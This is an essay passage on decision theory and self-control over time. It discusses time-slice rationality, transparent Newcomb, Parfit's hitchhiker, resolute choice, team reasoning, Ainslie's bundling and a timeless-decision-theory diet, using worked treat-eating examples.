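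Hedden accepts that such arguments sometimes exist. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple will pay for a series of trades that leaves them with the pie they started with. But their preferences were already faulty, because there cannot be more reason to want each pie than the next all the way round the cycle. In other cases nothing seems wrong with the preferences. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them one at a time. Anyone who eats infinitely many goes to Hell, and anyone who eats finitely many goes to Heaven. No single slice changes the outcome, so a person who wants Heaven first and apple second has reason to eat each slice and ends up in Hell. A bad sequence of choices is therefore poor evidence of faulty preferences, because it can also occur when the preferences are not faulty.

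Schwarz reaches a similar view of choice with a shorter argument in *Aggregating utility across time*. He thinks people should treat their future selves as they would treat other agents, and should judge a sequence by the preferences they have when they choose. Every decision is then a single decision, and their later choices are part of the state of the world. For the treat-eater, this makes eating today better by 1, however many treats the later selves will eat.

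But a person can separate the days in this way and still abstain. Hedden says his argument doesn't depend on whether causal or evidential decision theory is right. An evidential decision theorist can decide about today alone, treat tomorrow's self as a different agent, and still skip the treat because eating it would be bad news about what that agent will do. Hedden and Schwarz rule out treating all 30 days as a single option, but it would take a further argument to show that one's other selves' choices give no guidance about one's own.

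### Seeing the million

The separation of selves matters most when a person learns something between forming a plan and acting on it. The standard example is transparent Newcomb, the version of Newcomb's problem in which the person can see into both boxes before choosing. Before a 99 percent reliable predictor makes its prediction, it would be worth paying up to $979,010 for a device that guaranteed the person would leave the thousand behind, because someone who would leave it can expect to win that much more than someone who would take it. Once the person sees the million, leaving the thousand behind costs $1,000 and gains nothing.

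In a Substack post, Anthony DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to defend taking both boxes. He treats the person before and after seeing the boxes as two decision-makers who mostly share values but have different evidence. He also answers several objections.

DiGiovanni says the earlier self should decide for the later one if they can. An earlier self who can bind the later one doesn't need updateless decision theory, because binding is already the best choice from the earlier self's position. But merely intending that the later self will leave the thousand neither forces nor obliges them to do so, just as endorsing a social norm in public doesn't oblige other people to follow it. Even a weak influence on the later choice would be valuable. If an intention formed before the prediction made the person just one percentage point more likely to leave the thousand, and the predictor could tell which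 way they would go, that increase would be worth about $9,790. DiGiovanni doubts that intentions have as much influence as people suppose.

DiGiovanni's imagined opponent points out that there is always some gap between an intention and an act, so acting at all seems to require following through. DiGiovanni answers that in most cases nothing relevant changes during the gap, or else the intention settles the behaviour and leaves nothing to decide. In transparent Newcomb, however, the person has learned what is in the box and still has a choice to make. The opponent then raises everyday self-management, such as persuading oneself to go to the gym. DiGiovanni replies that in such cases the earlier self usually changes what the later self wants. After setting out for the gym and imagining the results, a person finds it easier to work out than to go home. Someone who has promised to keep a secret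 will, with luck, have a conscience that makes them not want to tell. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine working himself up so much beforehand that he would feel worse about taking both boxes when he could see the money.

It also doesn't help that both selves want the million, because the later self knows what the box contains and can't make the million any more likely to be there. DiGiovanni blames the earlier self for failing to bind the later one.

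The objection closest to Dai's theory is that the later self is choosing a policy rather than an act, and the policy of taking one box earns more money. DiGiovanni replies that the policy earns more only when judged by the prior, and the later self already knows what the box contains. Insisting that the later self should still judge by the prior assumes the updateless view, which is the point in dispute. An updateless theorist could make the same complaint about judging by present evidence. DiGiovanni prefers present evidence because he sees no independent case for measuring success from any perspective other than the chooser's own.

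At the end of the exchange, the opponent says that it would still be good, from the earlier self's point of view, for the later self to *believe* in updatelessness, and DiGiovanni agrees. He regards time-slice rationality as an account of what success means, and people who don't believe in it may succeed more easily by that standard. But he worries that belief in updatelessness will spread to cases where it doesn't help. Some writers use updateless arguments to support views about how to reason from one's own existence, although in that case there was never an earlier self who wanted to bind anyone. People may also mistake intentions for commitments, and then give up the thousand without having gained anything from being committed, because they could have decided otherwise all along.

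A commenter under the post points out that someone could treat their selves as separate and still follow functional decision theory, the successor to timeless decision theory. The commenter thinks such a person would take one box when the million is hidden but both when it is visible, and would refuse to pay Omega after seeing tails.

### Why not just pay?

Joe Carlsmith brings out what is odd about this position with a question about *Parfit's hitchhiker*, in which a traveller will die in the desert unless a driver, who reads faces very well, believes the traveller will pay for the ride once in the city. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a page on GreaterWrong, explains that a causal decision theorist knows they will see no point in paying once they reach the city, since refusing can't put them back in the desert. They therefore can't honestly promise to pay, and they die. The page treats the case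 as similar in structure to transparent Newcomb, with survival in place of the million.

Carlsmith says that in the desert he would gladly bind himself to pay, for example by setting up a bomb that would blow off his arm if he didn't. He then asks, in a passage DiGiovanni quotes, "why not skip all this expensive faff with the bomb" and simply pay.

DiGiovanni answers with another story, in which you and the driver have reached the city and you meet your mother, who wants you to live as much as you do. The driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because you are already safe. DiGiovanni thinks the traveller in the city is in the same position as the mother. Hedden's account of options supports this answer. Paying in the city is not an option for the traveller in the desert, who can only decide to pay, and that decision may not hold. The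 bomb works because it gives the person in the city a reason to pay, which the decision alone does not.

The driver's offer of a ride never depended on what the mother would do, however, which weakens the comparison. In a closer one, the driver would phone a friend who knew her well and set off only if the friend said she was the kind of mother who would burn the $5 afterwards. DiGiovanni would presumably still say that she should keep the money once her child was safe. Some readers will find that harder to accept, probably the same ones who think the traveller should pay.

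Carlsmith doesn't claim that success settles the matter, and in *Can you control the past?* he grants that "winning" is as ambiguous as "rational". People who take one box in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem tend to end up richer, but a person who takes both was choosing between $1,000 and nothing, and by that measure chose the winning option. Carlsmith takes one box anyway. His question about the bomb is more a request to compare two lives that differ only in the cost of the bomb than a proof of irrationality. DiGiovanni has to say that the more expensive life can contain the more rational choices.

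### Thirty days, with and without a lock

In the treat example, Hedden's view recommends sophisticated choice. He describes an academic invited to write an article. The best outcome would be to accept and write it, and the worst would be to accept and never write it. An academic who expects to procrastinate should therefore decline. Hedden adds that critics may still fault such a person for lacking control over their later selves, or for believing in their own weakness without good evidence, but that the decision to decline is not itself a mistake.

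Similarly, if the treat-eater can't bind their later selves, they eat every day, because foreseeing tomorrow's treat doesn't change today's +1.

But foresight does let them work out what a lock would be worth on any given day. Each later treat is worth −2 from today's standpoint, so today's self would give up as much as 2 units for every later treat that the lock prevented.

| When someone offers the lock | Later treats it would block | Most that self would pay |
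|---|---|---|
| Evening before day 1 | 30 | 60 |
| Day 1 | 29 | 58 |
| Day 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Day 29 | 1 | 2 |
| Day 30 | 0 | 0 |

A lock bought on day 1 works only if it takes enough effort to open. If any later self could open it without effort, the person would open it on day 30 to gain 1 unit. Foreseeing that, they would open it on day 29, since waiting would no longer protect the last day, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day back to day 2. But if opening the lock took slightly more than 1 unit of effort on the day, it would stay shut.

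Binding oneself can therefore take much less than Carlsmith's bomb. On day 1 the person could sign an agreement that each time they ate from day 2 onwards, they would immediately hand a friend something worth just over 1 unit. They would then never eat again, so they would never have to hand anything over. The agreement is worth 58 units to the self who signs it, provided the friend would enforce it and wouldn't release them on request. Sophisticated choosers do badly when no such friend is available, or when, as in transparent Newcomb, the chance to bind themselves has passed before they know they need it.

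This narrows the practical disagreement. Hedden and DiGiovanni both accept that people should bind their later selves when they can and when doing so is worthwhile. Hedden also mentions, without endorsing it, the idea that rationality requires the *ability* to bind oneself by deciding. Someone with that ability would eat on day 1 and abstain for the rest of the month without any lock. In cases like transparent Newcomb, they would act as an updateless chooser would if they decided before the prediction.

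Defenders of time-slice rationality would not accept that a later self has any duty to an earlier one. Suppose the treat-eater gives up 58 units for the lock on day 1 and finds on day 2 that it has jammed open. The 58 units are gone and today's treat is worth +1, so on the time-slice view the person should eat it. A resolute chooser would carry out the earlier plan anyway and leave the treat.

Some philosophers think this ignores something about how people reason over time. Podgorski (2016) defends norms that govern the process of changing one's mind, rather than the attitudes a person has at any one moment. Snedegar, in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017), argues for at least one such norm, to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Suppose the treat-eater resolves to have "only a few" treats this month but never settles which days. Each morning they can tell themselves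 that today is one of the few, and this doesn't contradict the plan on any single morning. Snedegar's norm would give them a reason to choose the days, though he also explores how the requirements of rationality at each moment might explain that reason.

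## The same conduct from plans or self-prediction

Time-slice theorists think a plan made last night does not by itself give a person a reason to follow it this morning. Other writers think plans or a little self-knowledge can keep a person steady for 30 days. Neither approach needs a theory about one computation that runs on many days.

### Carrying out a plan

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, examines the case for plans with an example. Someone on a coffee break wants to stream one episode of a TV show and then go back to work, but after the first episode they will want a second.

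| When | Likes best | Second | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | One episode | None | Two |
| After the first episode | Two episodes | One | None |
| After the break | One episode | None | Two |

A sophisticated chooser foresees that watching one episode would lead to watching a second, sees the choice as between none and two, and watches none. Yet at all three times this person would rather watch one episode than none. McClennen's resolute chooser plans to watch one, watches it and stops. McClennen argues that this is rational because at every moment, including the moment of temptation, the person prefers its outcome to that of sophisticated choice.

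Resolute choice also avoids the losses that come with binding. Giving up the first episode keeps the second out of reach, but at a large loss. Bermúdez makes the general point that people who bind themselves to a larger, later reward receive it minus what they give up to bind themselves, while resolute people receive all of it. If putting a lock on the treats meant losing 5 units on the evening before day 1, a sophisticated chooser would use the lock and end up at −5 by that evening's weights, while a resolute chooser would end up at 0.

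McClennen's argument compares watching one episode with watching none. But once the first episode is over, the viewer can no longer choose none and has to choose between one and two. Thoma thinks the argument fails at this point if rationality means doing well by the preferences one has when one acts, as many theorists implicitly assume. By that standard, the viewer should watch the second episode.

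The philosopher David Gauthier tried to avoid this result by judging ways of deliberating instead of single acts. In David Hume's story of two farmers, which Gauthier used, farmer A's crop ripens first. If B helps with it, A will have nothing to gain by helping B afterwards. B foresees this and doesn't help. Both would do better if A could give an assurance that B believed. Gauthier's rule is to keep an assurance whenever keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never given it. Someone known to follow the rule gets help with the harvest. Under the same rule, applied to resolutions, the viewer should stop after one episode, because without the resolution they would have watched none.

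Thoma replies that A wants the same things before and after the harvest, which gives A one standard for judging the rule. The viewer has no such standard, and after the first episode would rather have followed a rule that allowed two. Gauthier also pointed out that even a tempted viewer usually wants to stop at one episode *tomorrow*. This makes "always stop at one" better than "always give in", but "always stop at one, except today" is better still. Only a commitment to treat similar occasions alike would exclude the exception, and Thoma sees nothing in instrumental rationality that requires such a commitment. Timeless decision theory is an attempt to supply a reason for excluding the exception, namely that it isn't available to someone who will reason the same way tomorrow.

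McClennen can instead treat the moments of a person's life, or time-slices, as partners who all gain from cooperating. Thoma tests this with two changes to the farmers' story. In the first, B harvests half of A's field without asking, while A is on a break, and expects help in return. A never agreed to anything and has no instrumental reason to help. If a later time-slice is a separate agent, it is in A's position, because it had no part in the resolution. In the second, A promised to help, but B has since taken a dislike to A and now wants to harvest alone. Helping B anyway would be bizarre. If the time-slices are all one agent, that agent has likewise changed its mind, so no one still wants the earlier plan carried out.

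Thoma's own solution is to stop treating preferences as the final standard. People usually prefer one outcome to another because of something they care about, such as getting their work done, and a tempting situation can make them lose sight of it. If what the viewer cares about supports watching only one episode throughout, then stopping is rational without any appeal to Gauthier or McClennen. Likewise, a treat-eater whose underlying concern is equal for every day should refuse each treat. This reasoning doesn't apply to a treat-eater who really does care half as much about later days. The momentary preference also sometimes better reflects what a person cares about, as in an example Thoma borrows from Andreou of a woman in labour who asks for an epidural after resolving to do without.

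Thoma thinks a plan itself makes some difference in one case. What the viewer cares about may permit both the ranking they have before the break and the one they have after the first episode. Both rankings put one episode above none, but someone who moves from the first ranking to the second can end up watching nothing. A plan to stick to either ranking prevents that.

### Asking what "we" should do

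Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, answers Thoma's objection to McClennen by adding a second agent. Gold's example is a packet of biscuits, with the same pattern of preferences as the TV episodes. Eating one biscuit is best, but after one, another looks better.

According to a popular account of willpower, which Gold associates with Richard Holton and John Broome, it is rational for a person who has formed an intention not to reopen the question. Gold finds this too fragile. If a friend offers a second biscuit, a person who remembers resolving to refuse can infer from the resolution that they probably now want the biscuit. Once they start to think about it, the account no longer gives them a reason to refuse. Holton himself allows that it would be rational to change one's mind after reconsidering.

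Gold instead borrows *team reasoning* from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who asks "what should I do?" concludes that they should defect, while a player who asks "what should *we* do?" concludes that both should cooperate, and then does their own part. Gold applies this to one person over time. The tempted time-slice can ask what the person as a whole should do and what its own part is. It can then conclude on the spot that it should leave the second biscuit, without any rule that earlier intentions must persist.

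Gold replies to Thoma's dilemma by distinguishing how time-slices relate to each other from how they relate to the whole person. They relate to each other like successive governments of one country. Each is sovereign and can repeal what the last one enacted, so Gold grants that a later slice's preferences override an earlier one's. But each government also acts for the country, whose interests don't change with every new government. When a slice sees itself as acting for the whole person, it follows the plan because the plan is best for that person, without owing the earlier slice anything.

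Team reasoning involves more than caring about one's other selves. In the treat example, equal concern for every day would be enough, since each treat does more harm than good. It may not be enough when a goal needs effort on several occasions. Suppose passing an exam is worth 12 units and takes three evenings of study, each of which subtracts 2. A slice that cares equally about all three evenings, but expects the other two to be idle, will stay idle too, because one evening of study would lose 2 units and achieve nothing. A team reasoner starts from the best combination, which is to study on all three evenings for a net gain of 6.

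Team reasoners must still allow for lapses. Gold adopts a refinement from the economist Michael Bacharach, in which each member has some probability ω (omega) of thinking as part of the team. In the exam example, if those who do so study and the rest don't, the plan is worth

12ω³ − 6ω

before the first evening. That is positive only when ω exceeds about 0.71. At 0.9 the plan is worth about 3.3, and at 0.6 it is worth −1, so someone who lapses that often should not start.

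On this account, an intention is a message from an earlier slice of a person to later ones. The earlier slice works out the best plan and stores it in memory, so that later slices that think as the whole person can carry out their parts without working everything out again. Remembering the plan may also prompt a later slice to think that way. So a person can sensibly resolve to stop at one biscuit while knowing that the tempted slice, if it asked only what it should do itself, would rationally eat another.

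An obvious objection is that the tempted slice may have no reason to ask the team's question. Gold concedes that instrumental reasoning can't supply one, because such reasoning starts from somebody's ends, and the slice and the person have different ends. Resisting is rational for an agent who acts as the whole person, and giving in is rational for one who acts as the slice. We also can't justify acting as the whole person by its better results, because acting as a larger group might have better results still, and the same argument would end up requiring us to act for all of humanity.

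Gold sketches two replies from outside decision theory. The first is that people have projects, such as staying healthy, that make sense only for someone who persists over time, so pursuing them already means acting as a person over time. A shared project, though, could equally lead someone to act as part of a group. The second is Michael Bratman's view that people who make plans have good reason to value governing their own lives over time, although rationality doesn't require them to. Both replies will appeal mostly to people who already see their lives this way. Still, Gold's account doesn't require the days, or the reasoning on them, to be alike. Two very different evenings can belong to one plan, whereas timeless decision theory can't connect them if they involve different computations.

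### Cooperating with a past self

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a recent proposal by the blogger Schmied, tries to derive the advice of timeless and updateless decision theory from loyalty to earlier selves. Schmied notes that everyone would like to bind their later selves in some situations, and suggests making one general promise now, "the great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have bound oneself to do. Someone who has made this promise pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. They may still think that paying gains them nothing, but they feel that it would be wrong to let their past self down. Schmied doesn't regard this as the deepest account of the matter, and offers it mainly as a way to make the advice easier to accept.

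In the comments, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggests that which act is rational and which method of deciding is rational are two different questions, and that Newcomb's problem shows the answers can differ. He compares this to the old dispute in ethics over whether to judge acts or rules by their consequences. A commenter whom Schmied addresses as Wei, apparently Wei Dai, objects that these theories were meant to give an account on which people should do what is rational at all times. Until someone has shown that aim to be hopeless, Wei doesn't want to concede that we should make our later selves irrational. Schmied answers that rationality may have two sides, one concerned with choices and one with commitments.

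Another commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, says that a causal decision theorist who makes the promise does not become a functional decision theorist. The promise can affect only predictions made after it, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to extend it to earlier ones. Schmied replies that hardly anyone has been predicted accurately enough for this to matter. The reply seems right for a dieter or a saver, since no predictor is involved.

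It is unclear whether the promise leaves the later self anything to decide. Schwarz describes people who bind themselves in Newcomb's problem as turning their future selves into automatons, who carry out the plan without making a decision. If the great commitment works like that, every decision theory already recommends making it when it is beneficial. If it doesn't, the later self still faces a choice, and the commitment gives a later self who cares nothing for past selves no reason to be loyal. One commenter would give up a few hundred dollars for a past self but would not burn to death for one, which suggests that this loyalty is an ordinary preference that others can outweigh.

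The treats raise a further problem, which updateless decision theory shares. Preferences on the evening before favour a different policy from preferences on day 1. Schmied deliberately leaves the details of the commitment to be filled in later, but someone deciding whether to eat the first treat needs to know which past self's preferences to follow.

### Today's choice as a forecast

According to the psychiatrist George Ainslie, a person resists today's temptation because giving in would be a sign that they will give in to later ones too. This explains steady conduct without appealing to loyalty or a team.

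The explanation depends on how people discount delayed rewards. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, uses the formula

present value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. With k = 1 and delay in days, a reward of 6 now is worth 6, and a reward of 10 tomorrow is worth 10/2 = 5, so the person takes the 6. A day earlier the same two rewards were worth 3 and 3.33, and the person wanted to wait for the 10.

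Now suppose the same choice comes up every five days, and the person must choose either all the smaller rewards or all the larger ones.

| Pair | 6 on the day | 10 a day later | Running total, smaller | Running total, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| In 5 days | 1.00 | 1.43 | 7.00 | 6.43 |
| In 10 days | 0.55 | 0.83 | 7.55 | 7.26 |
| In 15 days | 0.38 | 0.59 | 7.92 | 7.85 |
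| In 20 days | 0.29 | 0.45 | 8.21 | 8.30 |

With four pairs, the smaller rewards still have the higher total value, 7.92 to 7.85, but with five the larger rewards do, 8.30 to 8.21. The person is as impatient as before, but a one-day wait matters much less when both rewards are some way off, and the later pairs gradually outweigh the first. Ainslie calls this *bundling*.

Bundling would not help someone who discounted at a constant rate. If such a person prefers 6 now to 10 tomorrow, the smaller reward is worth more by the same proportion in every later pair, and so in the total. With the half-weight rule from the treat example, bundling takes fewer pairs to work than on Ainslie's curve. Two are enough, since the smaller rewards are worth 6 + 3 = 9 and the larger 5 + 5 = 10.

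But nobody is forced to choose the whole series at once. Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, states two conditions for bundling to produce self-control. The values of the separate rewards must roughly add up, which experiments with people and rats support. The person must also expect the whole series to depend on the present choice. Ainslie admits that the second condition is hard to test directly and defends it mainly with common experience and thought experiments. A dieter who eats a piece of chocolate does not visibly gain weight, but she loses her expectation that she will keep to the diet.

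Ainslie thinks this is what people have long called the will. Older writers noticed that strong-willed people choose by principle instead of by the details of the occasion, but couldn't explain why a principle has any force against temptation. On Ainslie's account, the force comes from the later rewards that the person sees as depending on the principle. The person can focus on the 6, know that they want it, and still hold out, whereas Holton's resolution works best if they don't focus on it.

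The main objection, which troubled Gauthier, is that a single exception is better by 1 than always waiting, however long the series. Taking the 6 today and the larger reward every time after that is worth 6 + 3.30 = 9.30, compared with 8.30 for always waiting. Ainslie replies that the person has to believe it will be the only exception. Someone who takes the 6 today while intending to wait next time will find the same excuse next time, and knows it. This is also why people who are tempted often look for a loophole, some feature of today that makes it not count.

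As with the treats, let d be the strength of the link, meaning how much holding out today raises the person's estimated chance of holding out on each later occasion. Holding out gives up 1 today but raises the expected later reward by d times the total advantage of the larger rewards in all the later pairs.

| Pairs in the series, counting today's | Advantage of the larger rewards after today | d needed to hold out |
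|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 2.18 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 2.50 | 0.40 |

The five-pair series that looked sufficient in the first table therefore works only if today's choice almost settles the later ones. Someone who treats a lapse as weak evidence about future choices needs a much longer series or a smaller temptation. If the later choices were already certain, whether good or bad, d would be zero and the person would take the 6.

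### Is the link a cause or a piece of evidence?

Described this way, bundling looks like a repeated Newcomb's problem, with later choices in place of the prediction. The person gives up a sure gain because taking it would be evidence that they will miss out on something more valuable. *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Ahmed 2018) also connects the two subjects, citing Nozick's paper and Broome's "An economic Newcomb problem" alongside Ainslie's work. A causal decision theorist will ask whether the lapse only reveals the person's later choices or helps cause them.

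In everyday cases it probably does both. A smoker who gives in on Monday learns about a weakness they already had. On Tuesday they also remember giving in, think less of their chances of quitting, and so see less point in refusing the next cigarette. Ainslie calls the process *recursive* because each prediction affects the choices it is about.

The second route can be enough to make a causal decision theorist hold out. Take a series of pairs with no known end, and suppose that one lapse would convince the person that they will always lapse. That belief would be self-fulfilling, because someone who expects to take every later 6 regardless would weigh only today's 6 against 5. Taking the 6 today would therefore gain 1 but cause a loss of at least 1.10 over the next four pairs, so it is better to hold out. This reasoning relies only on what the act causes. Cooperation can last in a repeated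 prisoner's dilemma in the same way, a comparison Ainslie makes, except that the penalty for defecting there is retaliation instead of lost confidence.

Self-prediction has two limits. First, a causal decision theorist who knows which pair is the last will take the 6 every time, by the same kind of backward argument as in the daily mugging. Diets and savings plans rarely have a known last day, which may be why they are the natural examples. Second, confidence and despair both sustain themselves. Two people with the same rewards and the same impatience can settle into opposite habits because they began with different expectations, and Ainslie accepts that his theory can't predict a person's choice from their incentives alone. Self-prediction makes either habit stable but doesn't determine which is better, a question a team reasoner can answer.

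The causal route also depends on later selves finding out what earlier ones chose. If a person forgot each choice overnight, a lapse today could not discourage them tomorrow, but it might still be evidence, as they chose, of what sort of person would be choosing next time. That evidence could give an evidential decision theorist, but not a causal one, a reason to hold out.

When both routes are open, the theories can differ on how much weight to give a lapse. Suppose there are 30 pairs, so that holding out requires d to exceed 0.40, and that a lapse would make each later larger choice 30 percentage points less likely through discouragement and would also reveal an existing weakness that lowers the chance by a further 20 points. An evidential decision theorist counts all 50 points and waits for the 10. A causal decision theorist counts only the 30 points from discouragement and takes the 6.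 A timeless decision theorist counts the extra 20 only so far as they come from repeating the same reasoning on later days, rather than from a craving or a weak memory that today's reasoning does nothing to determine.

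## When are two days the same choice?

Timeless decision theory connects today's choice with tomorrow's only if the same computation determines both. This is easy to check for two copies of a program with the same input. But a person offered the same treat on two mornings may be tired on one and cheerful on the other, and on the second morning remembers the first. Applying the theory to a diet therefore requires knowing how similar the days have to be.

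### The garlic knots

In 2011, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published an account of losing 100 pounds with this kind of reasoning. He used to stop at a pizza place for garlic knots on his walk home from class. He liked them a lot, but he hated being fat. One day he realized that he wouldn't be so fat if he didn't buy them every day. He asked himself whether he would choose never to have eaten any if he could have the full effect that same day. The answer was clearly yes, even though he didn't know how large the effect would be. He walked past and never stopped there for a snack again.

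Dieters usually weigh food now against a thinner body later, but Mowshowitz weighed all the knots against all their effects, as though both came at once. He thought this was justified because he would repeat that day's choice whenever he was in the same circumstances.

He soon applied the method to the rest of his diet. For each meal he decided how much was worth eating and forbade himself any more. To hold himself to this, he remembered that he would decide the same way next time, so he was deciding what he would always do. He cut three meals a day to two and gave up all snacks, which reduced what he ate by more than a third. He also weighed himself daily. When his weight fell below a baseline, he lowered the baseline and let himself cheat a little. When it was too far above, he ruled out any meal with more calories than his average. He therefore followed the same rule every day, even though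 he ate differently on different days.

Years later, Mowshowitz read Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary of timeless decision theory and concluded that he had been following it all along. People often object that the theory has no everyday use, because nobody meets other agents who reason exactly as they do. Mowshowitz answers that a person's own decisions at different times are always linked.

Mowshowitz doesn't recommend the diet to everyone. He writes that diets like it almost never work, and he thinks five unusual things helped him: extraordinary willpower in this area, a liking for rules, full belief in what he was doing, circumstances that let him tolerate some hunger, and treating every change as permanent from the start. One commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, objected that the same diet can make one person thin and another fat. He wrote about the method because it had worked for him, so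 his story is weak evidence of how often it works.

### Did the theory do any of the work?

Several readers doubted that the decision theory mattered. One thought causal and updateless decision theory would give the same advice about garlic knots. Another suspected that Mowshowitz had only needed something to convince himself with, and that quantum mechanics or evolutionary biology would have worked as well. A different reader disagreed, arguing that if one day of dieting makes almost no difference, a causal decision theorist, who decides only what to do now, is better off eating the knots whatever happens later, while followers of the other theories diet.

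The treat example shows why each side is partly right. Mowshowitz's question compares all the pleasure with all the harm without discounting, so it both adds up the days and removes present bias. Either change is enough to make the person abstain. With present bias, eating every day is worth −57, against 0 for abstaining. Without it, each treat does more harm than good, so even a causal decision theorist would refuse it. The readers who saw no role for timeless decision theory are therefore right about someone whom the question cures of present bias, but wrong about someone who still has that bias and abstains only because the choices on other days seem to depend on today's. The weight loss would look the same in both cases, so it can't show which one occurred.

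A different reader proposed a simpler account, in which Mowshowitz had noticed that he was following a strategy of eating too much every day, and comparing strategies doesn't require a new decision theory. This explains why he looked beyond one portion, but "eat today and never again" is also a strategy, and on day 1 it is the best one. Mowshowitz ruled it out because he believed he would choose the same way next time.

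Another commenter argued that people who discount future rewards hyperbolically, like the treat-eater, really are in a prisoner's dilemma with their later selves, so a theory about cooperating with agents who reason alike applies to them. Someone replied that this was true, but that these people could also escape the dilemma by discounting at a constant rate. That would help only people who can choose how they discount.

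Another explanation is purely psychological. One reader noticed that Mowshowitz had moved the comparison into the past by asking what his body would be like if he had never eaten the knots. The reader suggested that people tend to find the past more concrete than the future, so the harm may have seemed more real to Mowshowitz.

Another reader applied the same assumption to the doughnuts in an office cafeteria. One 180-calorie doughnut a day, five days a week for 50 weeks, comes to about 13 pounds a year at 3,500 calories per pound of body weight. The reader claimed not to be deciding anything about tomorrow, when a different situation might call for a different choice. Assuming that every day would go the same way only made the effect of one doughnut large enough to compare with a goal. A causal decision theorist can use this method too, because each doughnut does contribute a small share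 of the 13 pounds.

### Moods, boundaries and side effects

The blog post *TDT for Humans* (alkjash, 2018) first states the method in its strong form, which is to commit yourself, with every decision, to deciding the same way in all conceptually similar situations. The post invites readers to try this for a week, then gives three reasons why people can't literally do it without deceiving themselves.

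The first is that a person's motives change. alkjash pictures the mind as a loose group of "spirits", each serving one need, such as hunger, friendship or curiosity. Only one or two are in charge at a time. They have different information and values, and they are hard to predict. After watching a whole season of *Game of Thrones* on a flight from China, alkjash was in a nasty mood for a day, and thinks a better choice of comedies on the plane might have prevented it. The spirit in charge today cannot decide for those in charge later.

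A follower of timeless decision theory could answer that two days need not match in every respect to count as the same choice. Two people who would draw quite different pictures may still reason identically about a simple game, and only that shared reasoning matters for the game. This answer works well when moods don't change the payoffs. But a bad mood can change how much a treat is worth to someone, and then the person is reasoning about different payoffs on the two days.

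The second reason is that people can redraw the boundary of "similar situation" whenever it suits them, for example because today is a birthday, the treat is a new kind, or the week has been hard. alkjash calls this conceptual gerrymandering and thinks that stating the boundaries clearly reduces it but can't end it, because life varies in too many ways to list in advance. Even reading an article can make two situations that used to look alike look different. Some temptations leave less room for this than others. One of Mowshowitz's readers used his method to start flossing every night, and said it worked because the situation after dinner was practically identical each time.

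The third reason is that every act changes the person who performs it. Repeating an act makes it easier and wears down any aversion to it, even if the person wanted to keep that aversion. So by the second day, the first day's choice has already changed the person choosing. Unlike the other two difficulties, this one gives today's choice an ordinary causal influence over tomorrow's.

In the comments, a reader suggested a gentler wording of the method, in which you don't need to commit to anything because you will already decide the same way in similar situations. You only have to notice this and weigh the pros and cons. A reply, apparently from alkjash, pointed out that today differs from most other days because today you are thinking about the decision. Even people on a diet consciously decide only a small fraction of the times they eat, so most later meals may involve no reasoning that could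 match today's.

### The Ten Percent Shift

In place of the strong method, alkjash offers the Ten Percent Shift, which assumes that each time you make a choice it gets 10 percent easier. Going to the gym takes 100 units of willpower on day 1, 90 on day 2 and 80 on day 3. After ten days the habit costs nothing. The post puts the total at 500 units, but 100 + 90 + … + 10 comes to 550. (If each visit cost 10 percent less than the one before, the series would instead run 100, 90, 81 and so on. The first ten visits would cost about 651 units and the eleventh would still cost about 35.)

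alkjash turns this into a rule for choosing: act as if one decision earned 10 percent of the value of making that decision forever. On this view, a single refusal loses you 10 pounds instead of 100, and you need ten in a row for the full reward. Ten refusals in a row will also have come from many moods and many settings, so the person has better grounds for treating the next occasion as one of the same kind. That protection depends on the settings, however. Ten refusals at an office desk tell a person little about a wedding.

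The exact number matters for the first treat, although the post says it doesn't. Suppose abstaining on day 1 earns 10 percent of the benefit of avoiding the 29 later treats, which is 29 × 2 = 58. The person then gains 5.8 for giving up 1, and should abstain. One commenter liked the model but thought that, personally, 1 percent was closer. At 1 percent, the person gains only 0.58 and should eat the treat. The gym habit also takes much more willpower at that rate, since 100 + 99 + … + 1 is 5,050 units over 100 days.

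alkjash presents the rule as the proper weakening of timeless decision theory. But its main assumption is that doing something makes it easier to do again, and a causal decision theorist would count that as readily as anyone. A person can therefore live by the Ten Percent Shift without accepting any part of the theory that it weakens.

The same commenter also gave a more practical reason for weakening the method. They said the claim that today's decision settles all similar ones is "not actually literally true", and that believing it can do harm. If you take one missed gym session as proof that you are the kind of person who never goes, one bad day can start a spiral of shame and discouragement that makes the next session harder. People in this position may first need to learn that missing one session doesn't mean they will miss the rest. The commenter would say only that deciding something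 today makes the same decision more likely later.

Believing that one lapse settles every later day can turn one lapse into many. Suppose someone abstains from treats for nine days and eats one on day 10. If they hold this belief, they now expect to eat on all 20 remaining days. Nothing they do on day 11 seems able to change that, so they gain 1 by eating then too. Suppose instead they believe that eating on one day only makes eating on each later day 5 percentage points more likely. They then expect the lapse to lead to one extra treat over the rest of the month. On day 11, with 19 days still to come, eating is worth 1 − 38 × 0.05 = −0.9, so they go back to abstaining.

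### A test for the treats

The weaker claim leads to a number that a person can try to estimate: d, the amount by which eating today raises the chance of eating on each later day. On day 1, as before, eating is worth

1 − 58d

and abstaining is better once d exceeds 1/58, or about 1.7 percentage points. The days don't have to be nearly identical. A link so weak that the person would hardly notice it from one day to the next is enough, provided that it lasts all month.

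As the month goes on, fewer later treats remain and the link has to be stronger.

| Day | Later days left | d above which abstaining is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 1.7 points |
| 11 | 19 | 2.6 points |
| 21 | 9 | 5.6 points |
| 26 | 4 | 12.5 points |
| 29 | 1 | 50 points |
| 30 | 0 | None is high enough |

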